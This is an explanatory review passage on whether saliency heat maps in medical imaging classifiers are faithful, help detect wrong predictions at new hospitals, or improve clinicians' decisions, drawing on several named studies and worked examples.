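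In gradient maps from the most robust network, the hottest 15% of pixels contained 62.7% of the marked points, compared with 25.8% for the ordinary network. A random 15% of pixels would contain about 15% of the points. With Integrated Gradients, the figure for the ordinary network was 10.6%, worse than random.

Robustness may not be the only cause of the large difference between the robust and ordinary networks. The networks also differ in design, and the ordinary one was less accurate on unaltered images (93.5%, compared with at least 97.6% for the others). Among the five robust networks, those that resisted attack better did not reliably produce better maps. The fourth most robust covered 60.9% of the points, almost as many as the most robust, while the third covered only 48.0%.

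Another explanation is that robust networks respond mainly to strong edges and shapes. A fracture is a break in the edge of a bone, so a map that traced bone edges would cover many of the surgeons' points even if the network relied on something else. Such a map might do much worse on a faint haze in the lung. Najafi and colleagues could test part of this explanation by computing maps for healthy bones, which their count of marked points leaves out. If the maps highlight the edges of healthy bones just as closely, the position of the highlighting on a broken bone is weak evidence that the network has recognised the fracture.

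### What would show that a map is more faithful

None of these four medical studies measured faithfulness, so they don't show whether adversarial training made the maps more accurate about the network or only nicer to look at. Work outside medicine suggests the answer may be mixed. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on images of clothing and everyday objects. Adversarial training made the maps sparser, and they changed less under faint noise that didn't alter the prediction. But it could harm another kind of stability, which is measured by comparing the change in the map with the change in the network's output.

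A planted marker, like the hospital tag in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, would show more clearly whether adversarial training makes saliency maps of medical images more faithful. Researchers could train one network normally and another adversarially on the marked images, then measure how far each network's prediction falls when they erase the marker. If adversarial training helps, the intensity of the map on the marker should match the size of that fall more closely in the second network. If the second network depends on the marker but its map shows a sharp, convincing spot on the lung, the training has only made the misleading map harder to notice.

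## Using maps to catch wrong predictions at a new hospital

Doctors at a hospital that has just installed a classifier need to know which of its predictions are wrong, but they have no labels to check them against. In a Stanford policy brief, Cheuy, Na and colleagues write that many radiology tools run with limited monitoring, which leaves clinicians to judge for themselves which outputs are reliable. Saliency maps could help if wrong predictions tended to come with odd-looking maps. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on the two networks of the running example.

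### A test at three sites

The study tested DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16 on 25,554 radiographs: 21,834 from the NIH, which also supplied the training images, 720 from Stanford, and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam. It covered 12 findings matched across the three collections, though only eight have labels at Stanford. Each pairing of a radiograph with a labeled finding counts as one decision, for a total of 303,768 per network. Panels of three or five radiologists agreed on the Stanford and Hanoi labels, so those are more reliable than the NIH labels.

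Both networks still ranked patients well at the new sites. DenseNet-121's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on the findings shared with Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on those shared with Hanoi, perhaps because the labels there are cleaner. The thresholds transferred much worse. At Stanford, DenseNet-121's sensitivity for enlarged hearts dropped from 40.9% to 13.6%, while the transformer's sensitivity for atelectasis rose from 49.5% to 70.0%. Each network therefore made a different mix of errors at each site, and between 47% and 66% of its flags were wrong. A warning about individual cases would be especially useful here.

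Before the analysis, Chapagai and colleagues set down three hypotheses:

- Maps for the same finding concentrate less on the chest at a new hospital.
- Wrong flags have less concentrated maps than correct ones.
- Adding this concentration to the network's own confidence catches more errors at a new hospital.

Fixing the hypotheses in advance matters because, with two networks, three sites and 12 findings, anyone who searched long enough would find some combination in which the maps seemed to work.

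### Enrichment, margin and error-detection AUC

They measured the concentration of a map by its anatomical enrichment:

*E* = (share of the heat inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

If 80% of the heat lies in a region that covers half the image, *E* is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Evenly spread heat gives 1, and heat entirely inside this region gives 2. Dividing by the region's size keeps the comparison between hospitals fair, because some films show more of the shoulders and abdomen than others.

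The chest region is a single shape drawn around software outlines of the lungs and heart, with a small border. On average, it contained 96% to 99% of the area that radiologists had marked as diseased. Because the region includes both lungs, the enrichment drops when heat falls on a shoulder or a corner marker but not when it falls on the wrong lung.

The measure of confidence is the decision margin, the distance between the network's score and the threshold:

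*m* = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] − ln[*t*/(1 − *t*)]

Here *p* is the probability and *t* is the threshold, and the logarithms turn both back into raw scores. With a threshold of 0.65, a probability of 0.70 gives a margin of 0.23 and a probability of 0.95 gives 2.33. A negative margin means no flag. The further the margin is from 0 in either direction, the more confident the network is. Computing the margin doesn't require a label or a map.

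To compare the two warnings, Chapagai and colleagues calculated an error-detection AUC. This is the chance that a random correct flag gets a higher score than a random wrong flag, so 0.5 means the score is useless for finding errors. It differs from the usual AUC, which compares diseased with healthy cases. Five invented flags show how it works:

| Flag | Enrichment | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.7 | 1.2 |
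| Correct | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Wrong | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Wrong | 1.4 | 0.1 |

Pairing each correct flag with each wrong one gives six pairs. The correct flag has the higher enrichment in three of them, so enrichment has an error-detection AUC of 0.5. The correct flag has the larger margin in five, so margin has an AUC of 0.83.

### Wrong flags had equally good maps

The table gives the real results for flags. Its "change" rows show the effect of adding enrichment to a detector that already used two signs of confidence: the margin, and how closely the network's probabilities for a radiograph matched those for its mirror image. Chapagai and colleagues fitted this detector on half of the NIH test patients and tested it on the other half and at the new sites.

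| Error-detection AUC | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121: margin | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| DenseNet-121: enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| DenseNet-121: change from adding enrichment | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |
| ViT-B/16: margin | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.681 |
| ViT-B/16: enrichment | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| ViT-B/16: change from adding enrichment | 0.000 | +0.005 | +0.002 |

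Enrichment was close to chance at identifying wrong flags everywhere except for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. Adding it to the detector improved the AUC by 0.005 at most, and the 95% confidence intervals exclude a gain above 0.011 for either network at any site. The margin did better, but still identified wrong flags only modestly well. At the NIH, when a wrong flag from DenseNet-121 was paired with a correct one, the wrong flag had the larger margin in about 35% of pairs.

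In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's 1,160 flags were wrong. If the hospitals acted on only the half with the largest margins, 42.1% of those flags would be wrong, compared with 50.3% for the half with the highest enrichment. At the NIH, choosing by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag (64.8% wrong compared with 63.6%). Choosing by margin would still discard about 168 of the 504 correct flags in Hanoi, so it makes more sense to check the flags with smaller margins more closely than to ignore them.

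A doctor who treated heat outside the chest as the warning sign would rarely have doubted a flag from DenseNet-121. Fewer than 3% of its flags had an enrichment below 1, although about half or more of the flags were wrong at every site. The maps would have made many wrong flags look trustworthy, probably because whatever in the chest raises the model's score also produces heat on the map.

Although the values in the full class activation map sum to the score, apart from a constant, enrichment was almost unrelated to the margin for flags. The location of the heat could therefore have added information about errors beyond the margin, but the test found very little such information.

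The Grad-CAM maps of both networks passed the randomisation test. With random weights in the final classification layer, the average correlation between the original maps and the new ones was 0.03 for DenseNet-121 and −0.13 for the transformer. A saliency method can therefore pass this test and still be useless for detecting errors.

### Why the warning reversed in Hanoi

At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector fitted there treated a concentrated map as a mild sign of error. In Hanoi, DenseNet-121's flags with more concentrated maps were more often correct, but the detector still treated concentration as a sign of error, and its error-detection AUC fell from 0.669 to 0.646.

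The use of Grad-CAM did not cause this result. On smaller samples, enrichment's AUC for detecting errors rose from 0.496 at the NIH to 0.600 in Hanoi with LIME maps, and from 0.454 to 0.556 with SHAP maps.

Much of the reversal probably comes from which findings the network flagged. For single findings, the typical error-detection AUC of DenseNet-121's enrichment was close to chance at both the NIH (0.51) and Hanoi (0.53). Pooling the findings can still give a higher AUC if the network is more often right about findings with concentrated maps.

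The published counts show how this could happen. DenseNet-121 flagged infiltration, a loose term for hazy shadows in the lung, 195 times in Hanoi. Only 58 patients there had it, so at least 137 of those flags (70%) were wrong. Infiltration also had some of the least concentrated maps, with a median enrichment of 1.33. Flags for enlarged hearts had the most concentrated maps, at 1.94, and made up 15% of all flags in Hanoi compared with 3% at the NIH. In Hanoi, 309 patients had an enlarged heart, so those flags were probably correct more often. Pooling the two findings would make a concentrated map look like a sign of a correct flag, even if concentration did not predict correctness within either finding.

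Chapagai and colleagues also mention differences in label quality and X-ray beam direction as possible causes. Whatever the cause, a hospital cannot know in advance whether the relation will be positive or negative. When the researchers refitted the detector with labelled cases from Hanoi, enrichment received a positive weight, but the gain for flags was only 0.009, with a confidence interval that included 0.

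Mirror agreement caused a milder version of the same problem. It was useless for flags from DenseNet-121 in Hanoi (0.489), and combining it with the margin was worse than using the margin alone (0.669 versus 0.685). A buyer should therefore be careful with any error warning that a vendor calibrated at another hospital, whether or not it uses maps.

### A good network with bad maps

Saliency maps can also make a model look less reliable than it is, as happened with the transformer. Its average AUC over the 14 NIH findings was 0.837, almost equal to DenseNet-121's 0.847. But on the 191 findings that radiologists had marked in the NIH images, Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the marked area 18.8% of the time for the transformer and 48.7% for DenseNet-121. For pneumothorax, the transformer's hottest point never fell inside the marked area, although the two networks detected the condition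 about equally well, with AUCs of 0.88 for the transformer and 0.89 for DenseNet-121.

At Stanford, the transformer's saliency maps were less accurate at locating findings that the transformer had correctly flagged. The hottest point on the map fell on 36.8% of all marked findings, but on only 15.1% of the flagged ones.

A better saliency method would not necessarily help to catch the transformer's errors, though it might make the maps more presentable. With LIME and SHAP, which Chapagai and colleagues considered more suitable for this network, enrichment's AUC for detecting errors stayed between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site.

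A hospital might instead use maps to monitor the whole classifier, tracking their average concentration over time. The first hypothesis was that maps become less concentrated at a new hospital. With DenseNet-121, this held for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. The median enrichment for enlarged hearts, for example, fell from 1.94 at the NIH to 1.71 at Stanford. But some of the transformer's maps became more concentrated and others less.

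Such a monitor could show that something about the images or patients had changed, but not whether the classifier had got worse. In Hanoi, some of DenseNet-121's maps became less concentrated while its average AUC rose, possibly because the labels were cleaner. At Stanford, the transformer's median enrichment over all flags rose from 0.99 to 1.20, in large part because the mix of findings was different, while its average AUC fell from 0.844 to 0.803. Someone watching only the maps would not know about the labels or the mix of findings.

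### A partial exception for missed findings

When DenseNet-121 did not flag a finding, its map unexpectedly tended to be more concentrated if the finding was present than if it was absent. The error-detection AUC of enrichment was 0.351 at the NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. In Hanoi, this means that the missed finding had the more concentrated map in about 78% of pairs of one missed and one absent finding. This fits the "attentive" misses that Zain and colleagues reported, in which the map highlighted disease that the network did not flag.

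Chapagai and colleagues interpret these cases as near misses, in which the disease produces strong evidence in one place but not enough to cross the threshold. If they are right, a doctor would be wrong to take reassurance from a neat map beside a negative answer. The margin already identifies most near misses, since their scores lie just below the threshold. The margin's AUC for detecting errors among DenseNet-121's unflagged findings was between 0.697 and 0.842.

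With the detector fitted at the NIH, adding enrichment improved the detection of missed findings by less than 0.008. Refitting the detector with local labels raised the gain from enrichment to 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and to 0.024 for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. These larger gains are the best evidence in the study that a map can improve detection beyond what confidence achieves alone, but Chapagai and colleagues added this analysis after the planned ones, so it needs confirmation on new data.

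Using the gain would also take a lot of work. In Hanoi, only 985 of DenseNet-121's 34,828 unflagged findings were misses, and most viewers would not show a map for a finding the network has not flagged. A hospital with labelled local cases can more simply use them to reset the thresholds. A lower threshold would have caught much of the oedema that DenseNet-121 missed at Stanford. Chapagai and colleagues recommend using the labels this way. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* also calls for validation on local data, threshold adjustment where necessary and continued monitoring after installation.

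### Limits of the study

The noisy NIH labels could hide a real link between maps and errors, but they can't explain the result at Stanford, where radiologists supplied the labels and enrichment was still no better than chance for either network. The Stanford sample is small, though, with 10 lung lesions and 16 cases of pneumothorax, so its results for individual findings are imprecise.

A more serious limitation is that enrichment reduces the whole map to one number. A radiologist might notice heat on the wrong lung, and other statistics, such as the disagreement between Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, might detect errors better. Chapagai and colleagues tested neither possibility. They also didn't run a reader study, so their results rule out one automatic check but don't show what doctors can learn from looking at the maps.

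### More hopeful claims about maps

Ridwan (2025), in *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection*, makes a much stronger claim for a different measure of the map. The method computes Grad-CAM 20 times for each child's chest radiograph, switching off random parts of the network each time, and records how much the heatmap varies. The variation was high in "critical regions" for 83% of false alarms but only 12% of correct pneumonia predictions.

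If this held up, it would be a far better warning than enrichment. But Ridwan does not compare it with the network's ordinary confidence, or with how much the score varies over the same 20 runs, so an unstable map may only reflect an unstable score. The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The precision and sensitivity imply eight false alarms in the 320 test images, but no whole number out of eight gives 83%. That percentage does match 30 of the 36 false alarms in another set of results, for 624 images. If both percentages refer to those images, the warning would mark about 30 wrong flags and 46 correct ones. All the images come from one collection, so the result doesn't show whether the warning would work at a new hospital.

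Other papers disagree about what a map looks like when the network is wrong. Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, writes that in brain tumour scans the highlighted area tended to scatter or shift off the lesion when the prediction was wrong. The paper doesn't measure this, and all eight of its example maps are for correct predictions. Sharma also writes that the cases with scattered or shifted maps already had high uncertainty scores, so the maps might add nothing to those scores even if the pattern is real.

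*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026), by contrast, reports that across 1,000 images of organs, the maps were slightly more concentrated when the network was unsure and the method gave several possible labels. The paper takes this as confirmation that the network focuses on ambiguous structures. But more scattered maps could have been explained just as easily, as the network failing to find a relevant structure. Neither scattered nor concentrated maps reliably indicate error across tasks.

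The check might be more useful when a disease shows mainly in a small area. *Evidential Deep Learning with conditional entropy for glaucoma detection* (2026) suggests that heat away from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, could help doctors spot glaucoma that the networks missed. The signs of glaucoma are mainly at the disc, so this is a more specific test than whether the heat lies somewhere in the chest. But the networks' uncertainty scores also tended to be higher for missed cases than for detected ones. The map would be worth using only if it revealed misses that the scores don't, without flagging too many healthy eyes.

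### Confidence and its competitors

Model confidence has been better than saliency maps at catching wrong predictions, at least on images similar to the training data. Sharma also ran each network 20 times with random parts switched off and measured how uncertain the averaged prediction was. Accuracy was about 96% on all 1,112 test images and 98% once the most uncertain 5% were set aside, so roughly half of the errors were among the 56 or so images removed. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, withholding 1.80% of predictions removed 35.3% of the errors. Each result comes from one public dataset, and neither study tested its rule at another hospital.

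More elaborate measures of confidence have not reliably improved on simple ones. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt et al., 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets and found that no advanced method consistently beat the network's plain output probability. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites a medical benchmark in which the data changed between training and testing, and no single score was best across settings. The failure of enrichment is less surprising given that many methods designed specifically to find errors have also struggled to beat plain confidence.

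A network's confidence score can't expose errors that the network makes with high confidence. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) addresses this by checking whether an image's internal features are typical of the class the network has chosen. The resulting score matched or improved on confidence in 382 of 385 tests with altered or unfamiliar images. These were everyday photographs, so the method still has to be shown to work on radiographs. But the result suggests that a network's internal values can contain information about errors that its confidence misses, even if a heat map is a poor way to extract it.

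Another option is to compare the model's predictions with those of other networks. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) monitored a commercial product for detecting bleeding in head CT scans. They trained five networks on the same task and counted how many agreed with the product. This requires no heat maps or access to the product's internals.

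Across 2,919 scans, the product was wrong in 8.5% of cases where all five networks agreed with it and 35% of cases where at least one disagreed. Most of the 138 errors with full agreement involved very faint bleeds or features that looked like bleeding, which all six networks misclassified, so full agreement can also give false reassurance.

How useful the warning is also depends on how common the disease is. When 30% of patients had a bleed, warnings about the product's negative answers could raise accuracy by a relative 3.4%, with false alarms in 1.1% of cases. When only 5% had one, the possible gain shrank to 0.41% and false alarms rose to 1.4%. Fang and colleagues therefore advise choosing the level of agreement that triggers a warning separately for each setting, since an emergency department sees many more bleeds than an outpatient clinic.

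## What the maps do to doctors' decisions

Doctors may learn more from a saliency map than a score such as enrichment measures. To find out, researchers need to show doctors the same predictions with and without the map. If they only compare doctors who see both with doctors who see neither, they can't tell whether the prediction or the map made the difference.

### What the map adds to the prediction

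Ud Din and colleagues found 34 studies that explicitly measured clinicians' decisions, and 23 of them reported an improvement. In one experiment they cite, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans alone, then with a model's predictions, and then with SmoothGrad maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the predictions and 88.5% with the maps added. The final 0.8-point gain was not statistically significant and may just reflect another look at the same scans.

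Most of the studies are also small, with ten or fewer clinicians in 33 of the 51 that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed. In the only one that tested the technology live, 45 physicians in an emergency department did not change their diagnoses when they saw predictions with Grad-CAM maps, although the model was accurate. Experiments outside the clinic may therefore overstate how much maps improve or worsen doctors' decisions.

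One of the more careful comparisons concerns diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, asked ten ophthalmologists to grade 1,796 retinal photographs under three conditions. The table shows how well they detected moderate or worse disease. (Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the reader correctly clears.)

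| | Alone | With predictions | With predictions and maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Specificity | 96.6% | 96.1% | 95.5% |

If 100 of 1,000 people at a screening clinic have moderate or worse disease, then by these averages, adding the maps would lead doctors to find about one more of them and raise about five more false alarms. The confidence intervals overlap, so neither difference is certain. But Sayres and colleagues found that predictions with maps made grading more accurate for patients with retinopathy and less accurate for patients without it, possibly because rescaling can put a vivid spot on the map of a healthy eye.

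*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the analysis, gives more detail on where maps help. In eyes with disease, doctors chose the correct grade out of five 47.5% of the time alone, 56.9% with the model's predictions, and 61.5% with both predictions and maps. The model alone was correct 57.5% of the time. The maps were most useful when the model's prediction was uncertain, when the photograph was poor, or when the eye had signs that doctors often miss, such as scars from laser treatment. In most other cases, they gave doctors no more help than the predictions alone.

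*Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018), Google's announcement of the study, reports the gains in accuracy and confidence but not the loss for healthy patients. It mentions the heat maps, but in both of its examples the doctors who did better had seen only the predictions.

Better evidence of a benefit comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest radiographs. Those who saw explanations with the predictions had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the predictions. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the whole gain must have come from specificity, which works out at about 77% with explanations and 68% without. The explanations in this experiment seem to have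 prevented false alarms, the opposite of what happened with healthy eyes.

In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read 912 CT images about 25% faster with Grad-CAM maps, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. But they always read each image without the map first, and seeing an image for the second time could by itself make the reading faster and more accurate.

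### A deliberately biased model

A saliency map may not help doctors reject a bad model, even if it helps them use a good one. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part online. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest radiograph, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

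The participants worked on two cases without help, six with AI predictions, and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Miliard reports in *JAMA research* that three of the six AI cases used a standard model and three used a model with a systematic bias. The study randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see only the predictions.

Participants were right 73% of the time without help. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives their accuracy with each model:

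| | Predictions only | Predictions and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered participants' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without maps and by 9.1 points with them. The 2.2-point difference was not statistically significant. The maps may still have had an effect, but even if the difference is real, they prevented only about a fifth of the loss.

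One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a map from a model trained to predict age but presented to clinicians as a pneumonia model. The map highlights the bones, whose density falls with age, rather than the lungs. This gave clinicians good reason to distrust the model's prediction, which was wrong, but some still diagnosed pneumonia.

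Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice such maps and stop relying on the model. AuntMinnie reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased with respect to patient demographics, which may be part of the explanation. To use the warning, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is outside the lungs, understand that this makes the prediction suspect, and give the prediction less weight. A clinician who does not know that a model can learn a patient's age from the bones may see highlighting there as a software quirk.

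The participants were also not radiologists, who might have reacted differently to a map that highlighted a collarbone. Each participant saw only three biased cases, so they had little chance to learn from experience that the model was unreliable. In clinical practice, they would see more cases but have less time. In an editorial published with the study, Khera and colleagues warned that time pressure would probably make such errors worse.

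### Accuracy when the advice is right and when it is wrong

Comparing a standard model with a biased one doesn't show how doctors respond to each piece of right or wrong advice. Wrong advice can strongly affect even specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. An explanation would have to counter this strong tendency to follow the AI's answer.

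The kind of explanation can strengthen that effect. In a 2022 experiment, 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest radiographs with simulated AI advice that was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some saw a box around the suspicious area, and others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis to compare with the patient's radiograph.

| Physicians' diagnostic accuracy | Box on the radiograph | Typical example |
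|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes clearly helped when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the two groups did about equally badly, but the experiment included fewer of these cases, so it could have missed a difference. Physicians with boxes also agreed with the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. Their ratings of how useful the advice was did not differ detectably between the two kinds of explanation, so a satisfaction survey would probably not have revealed the effect.

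If the figures in the table are exact, the boxes would produce more correct diagnoses overall unless the advice was wrong more than three quarters of the time, so faster agreement is not always bad. But no group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show that a box is better than no explanation. Radiologists drew the boxes by hand to imitate a good system, and a real heat map would often mark the area less precisely.

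Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used real heat maps from a poor model. The model had performed well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations of arms and hands from an Australian hospital. Calling every examination normal would have given the same score. In the study, 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers judged each image first without a heat map and then with one. They saw the model's diagnosis and stated confidence only after that.

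| Readers' accuracy | Alone | After the map | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Model wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

The maps made no difference when the model was right. When it was wrong, readers' accuracy was slightly lower after they saw the map, so there is no sign that the maps helped them notice the errors. The clearest harm was in examinations with an abnormality, where accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% in the paired analysis. The maps may have confused readers partly because they appeared before the diagnosis, so readers had to guess whether the highlighted area marked a fracture.

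The figures after the diagnosis are not directly comparable with the others, because readers judged the maps one image at a time but the diagnosis for the whole examination. Each participant also read only three examinations, and 43% of them used a mobile phone. The study is therefore much weaker than Jabbour's, but its model performed poorly without being deliberately made to, as a product might at a new hospital. Students said they had changed their minds after 23.5% of the maps and qualified radiographers after 14.3%, so less experienced staff may be easier to mislead.

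### Where, but not why

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, offer an argument for why maps can mislead a careful reader. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A heat map shows where in the image the model found something that influenced its output. It does not show what the model found there.
2. A highlighted area usually contains many features. At the base of a lung, the model may have responded to a hazy patch, the edge of the heart, a rib, or a texture that no doctor would notice.
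3. Doctors want a reason for the prediction, so they tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have used themselves.
4. If the heat is in a sensible place, the prediction then seems to have a sensible reason, but the reason came from the doctor.
5. The map therefore can't justify the prediction for an individual patient. Doctors should base their trust on thorough testing of the model.

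The argument holds even if the map shows exactly where the model looked, so a better saliency method would not answer it. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) gives some support for the gap between showing where a model looked and explaining why it reached its conclusion. In interviews about software that determines how far a cancer has spread, one type of explanation let readers check whether the AI had identified the right lesions, but not how it got from the lesions to a stage.

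The third premise is a claim about psychology, and Jabbour's experiment doesn't directly confirm it. The maps in that experiment highlighted bones, and a doctor looking for pneumonia has no obvious explanation for why bones would matter. Participants may have invented one anyway, or they may have ignored the map and followed the prediction. Ghassemi and colleagues explain how a plausible map can falsely reassure a doctor, but the results with the biased models show that an implausible map may not warn the doctor.

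Sometimes, though, a doctor needs to know only where to look. If a map highlights a possible small lung lesion, the radiologist can examine the spot and decide whether a lesion is there, whatever feature the model used. The map can therefore help without justifying the model's output. This could explain why explanations reduced false alarms in the lung lesion experiment, and why maps helped doctors notice laser scars in the eye. Maps are less useful for this when the highlighted area is large or the sign is ambiguous, because the doctor can't settle the question by looking.

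Developers can also avoid the problem by testing the reason a map suggests, for instance by erasing a chest tube from an image. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help with troubleshooting and auditing a model. A doctor with a few minutes for one patient usually can't run such a test, so a map that is useful to developers may be of little use to the doctor.

A third reply is that training could teach doctors to read maps better. This is plausible, because many of Jabbour's participants had never heard of biased AI. Sayres and colleagues also found that grading time fell most sharply for readers with maps, which suggests that people get used to them. But faster grading doesn't show better judgement, and neither study tested whether training helps doctors reject wrong predictions. In Dratsch's study, wrong advice had less effect on readers with more radiology experience, but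 it still affected them.

If the missing reason is the main problem, explanations in words might work better. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) compares several formats of written advice. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning gave the best diagnostic performance and helped radiologists rely on the advice more appropriately. A list of possible diagnoses, a familiar format for doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Written reasons give a doctor something specific to check against the image, but they may not describe how the model reached its answer any more faithfully than a heat map does.

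### Higher trust and better-placed trust

Many studies test whether explanations make doctors trust a model more. For patients, it matters more whether doctors trust the correct predictions and doubt the wrong ones. An invented example shows how much these two outcomes can differ. It assumes that rejecting wrong advice leads a doctor to the correct diagnosis and that rejecting correct advice leads to a wrong one.

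| | No map | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows right advice | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Doctor follows wrong advice | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| Doctor's accuracy if the model is right 90% of the time | 76% | 83% | 79% |
| Doctor's accuracy if the model is right 50% of the time | 60% | 55% | 75% |

Map A makes the doctor follow the model's advice more often, whether the advice is right or wrong. With a good model it gives the best results, so anyone who tested only a good model would recommend it. With a poor model, it gives worse results than no map. Map B lowers the doctor's overall trust but improves results with both models, because the doctor loses trust only in the wrong advice.

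When an experiment includes only correct advice, anything that makes people agree more often will raise their accuracy, so the results can't show whether a map helps people judge the advice or only makes them more likely to follow it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) included only correct advice and acknowledges this as a limitation. The same caution applies to *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), whose title limits the benefit to correct advice.

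Researchers sometimes expect doctors to use a model more when it is explained to them. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (2024), a study of lung nodules on CT, started from the hypothesis that radiologists would follow a model's recommendations more often if they could see the reasoning behind them. Following more recommendations would be an improvement only if the additional ones were right.

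Explanations often raise trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (2024) found a positive link in four of seven imaging studies, and Ud Din and colleagues report that trust or confidence increased in 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured it. The results for safety are much less favourable. Of the six studies that explicitly tested safety, two found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had deliberately chosen cases that the model got wrong. Both studies that found an improvement used designs meant to stop doctors from accepting advice too easily, such as presenting contrasting explanations.

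Lower trust can also be misplaced. In the study by Rainey and colleagues, average trust on a scale from 0 to 5 fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. That seems reasonable for a model that was wrong on nine of 21 examinations. But neither group had learned which answers to reject. After seeing all the feedback, both were still less accurate on the examinations that the model got wrong than they had been when working alone.

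*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) provides weak evidence that explanations help people judge when to trust a model. Participants tried to recognise genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, using either AI predictions alone or predictions with explanations. After a wrong prediction, their confidence fell by an average of 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without. After a right one, it rose by 0.409 with explanations and 0.296 without. However, the standard errors are large, and a wrong prediction could still lead participants to a wrong answer.

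## Judging a claim that rests on heat maps

People judging an imaging model often first see its heat maps in a journal figure, a product file or a sales presentation. Somebody has chosen which patients to show and which saliency method to run, and may even have trained the model to produce maps that look right. These choices can make a poor model look good or a good one look poor, even if nobody meant to mislead.

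### Six good examples

Suppose a brochure shows six radiographs, and in each one the hottest point of the map lies on the disease. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM maps managed this for 57.5% of the findings in the Stanford comparison with radiologists. If a company drew six of those findings at random, the chance that all six maps would hit is

0.575⁶ ≈ 0.036

or 3.6%. A company that picks its examples can show six hits every time. On average it would need to look through only about ten findings to collect them, since 6/0.575 is 10.4. The table repeats both calculations for other hit rates from the same study. They treat the findings as independent, which is only roughly true because one patient can have several.

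| Who or what placed the point | Hit rate | Chance that six random examples all hit | Findings to look through for six hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, Stanford | 88.8% | 49% | 7 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 57.5% | 3.6% | 10 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 38.1% | 0.3% | 16 |
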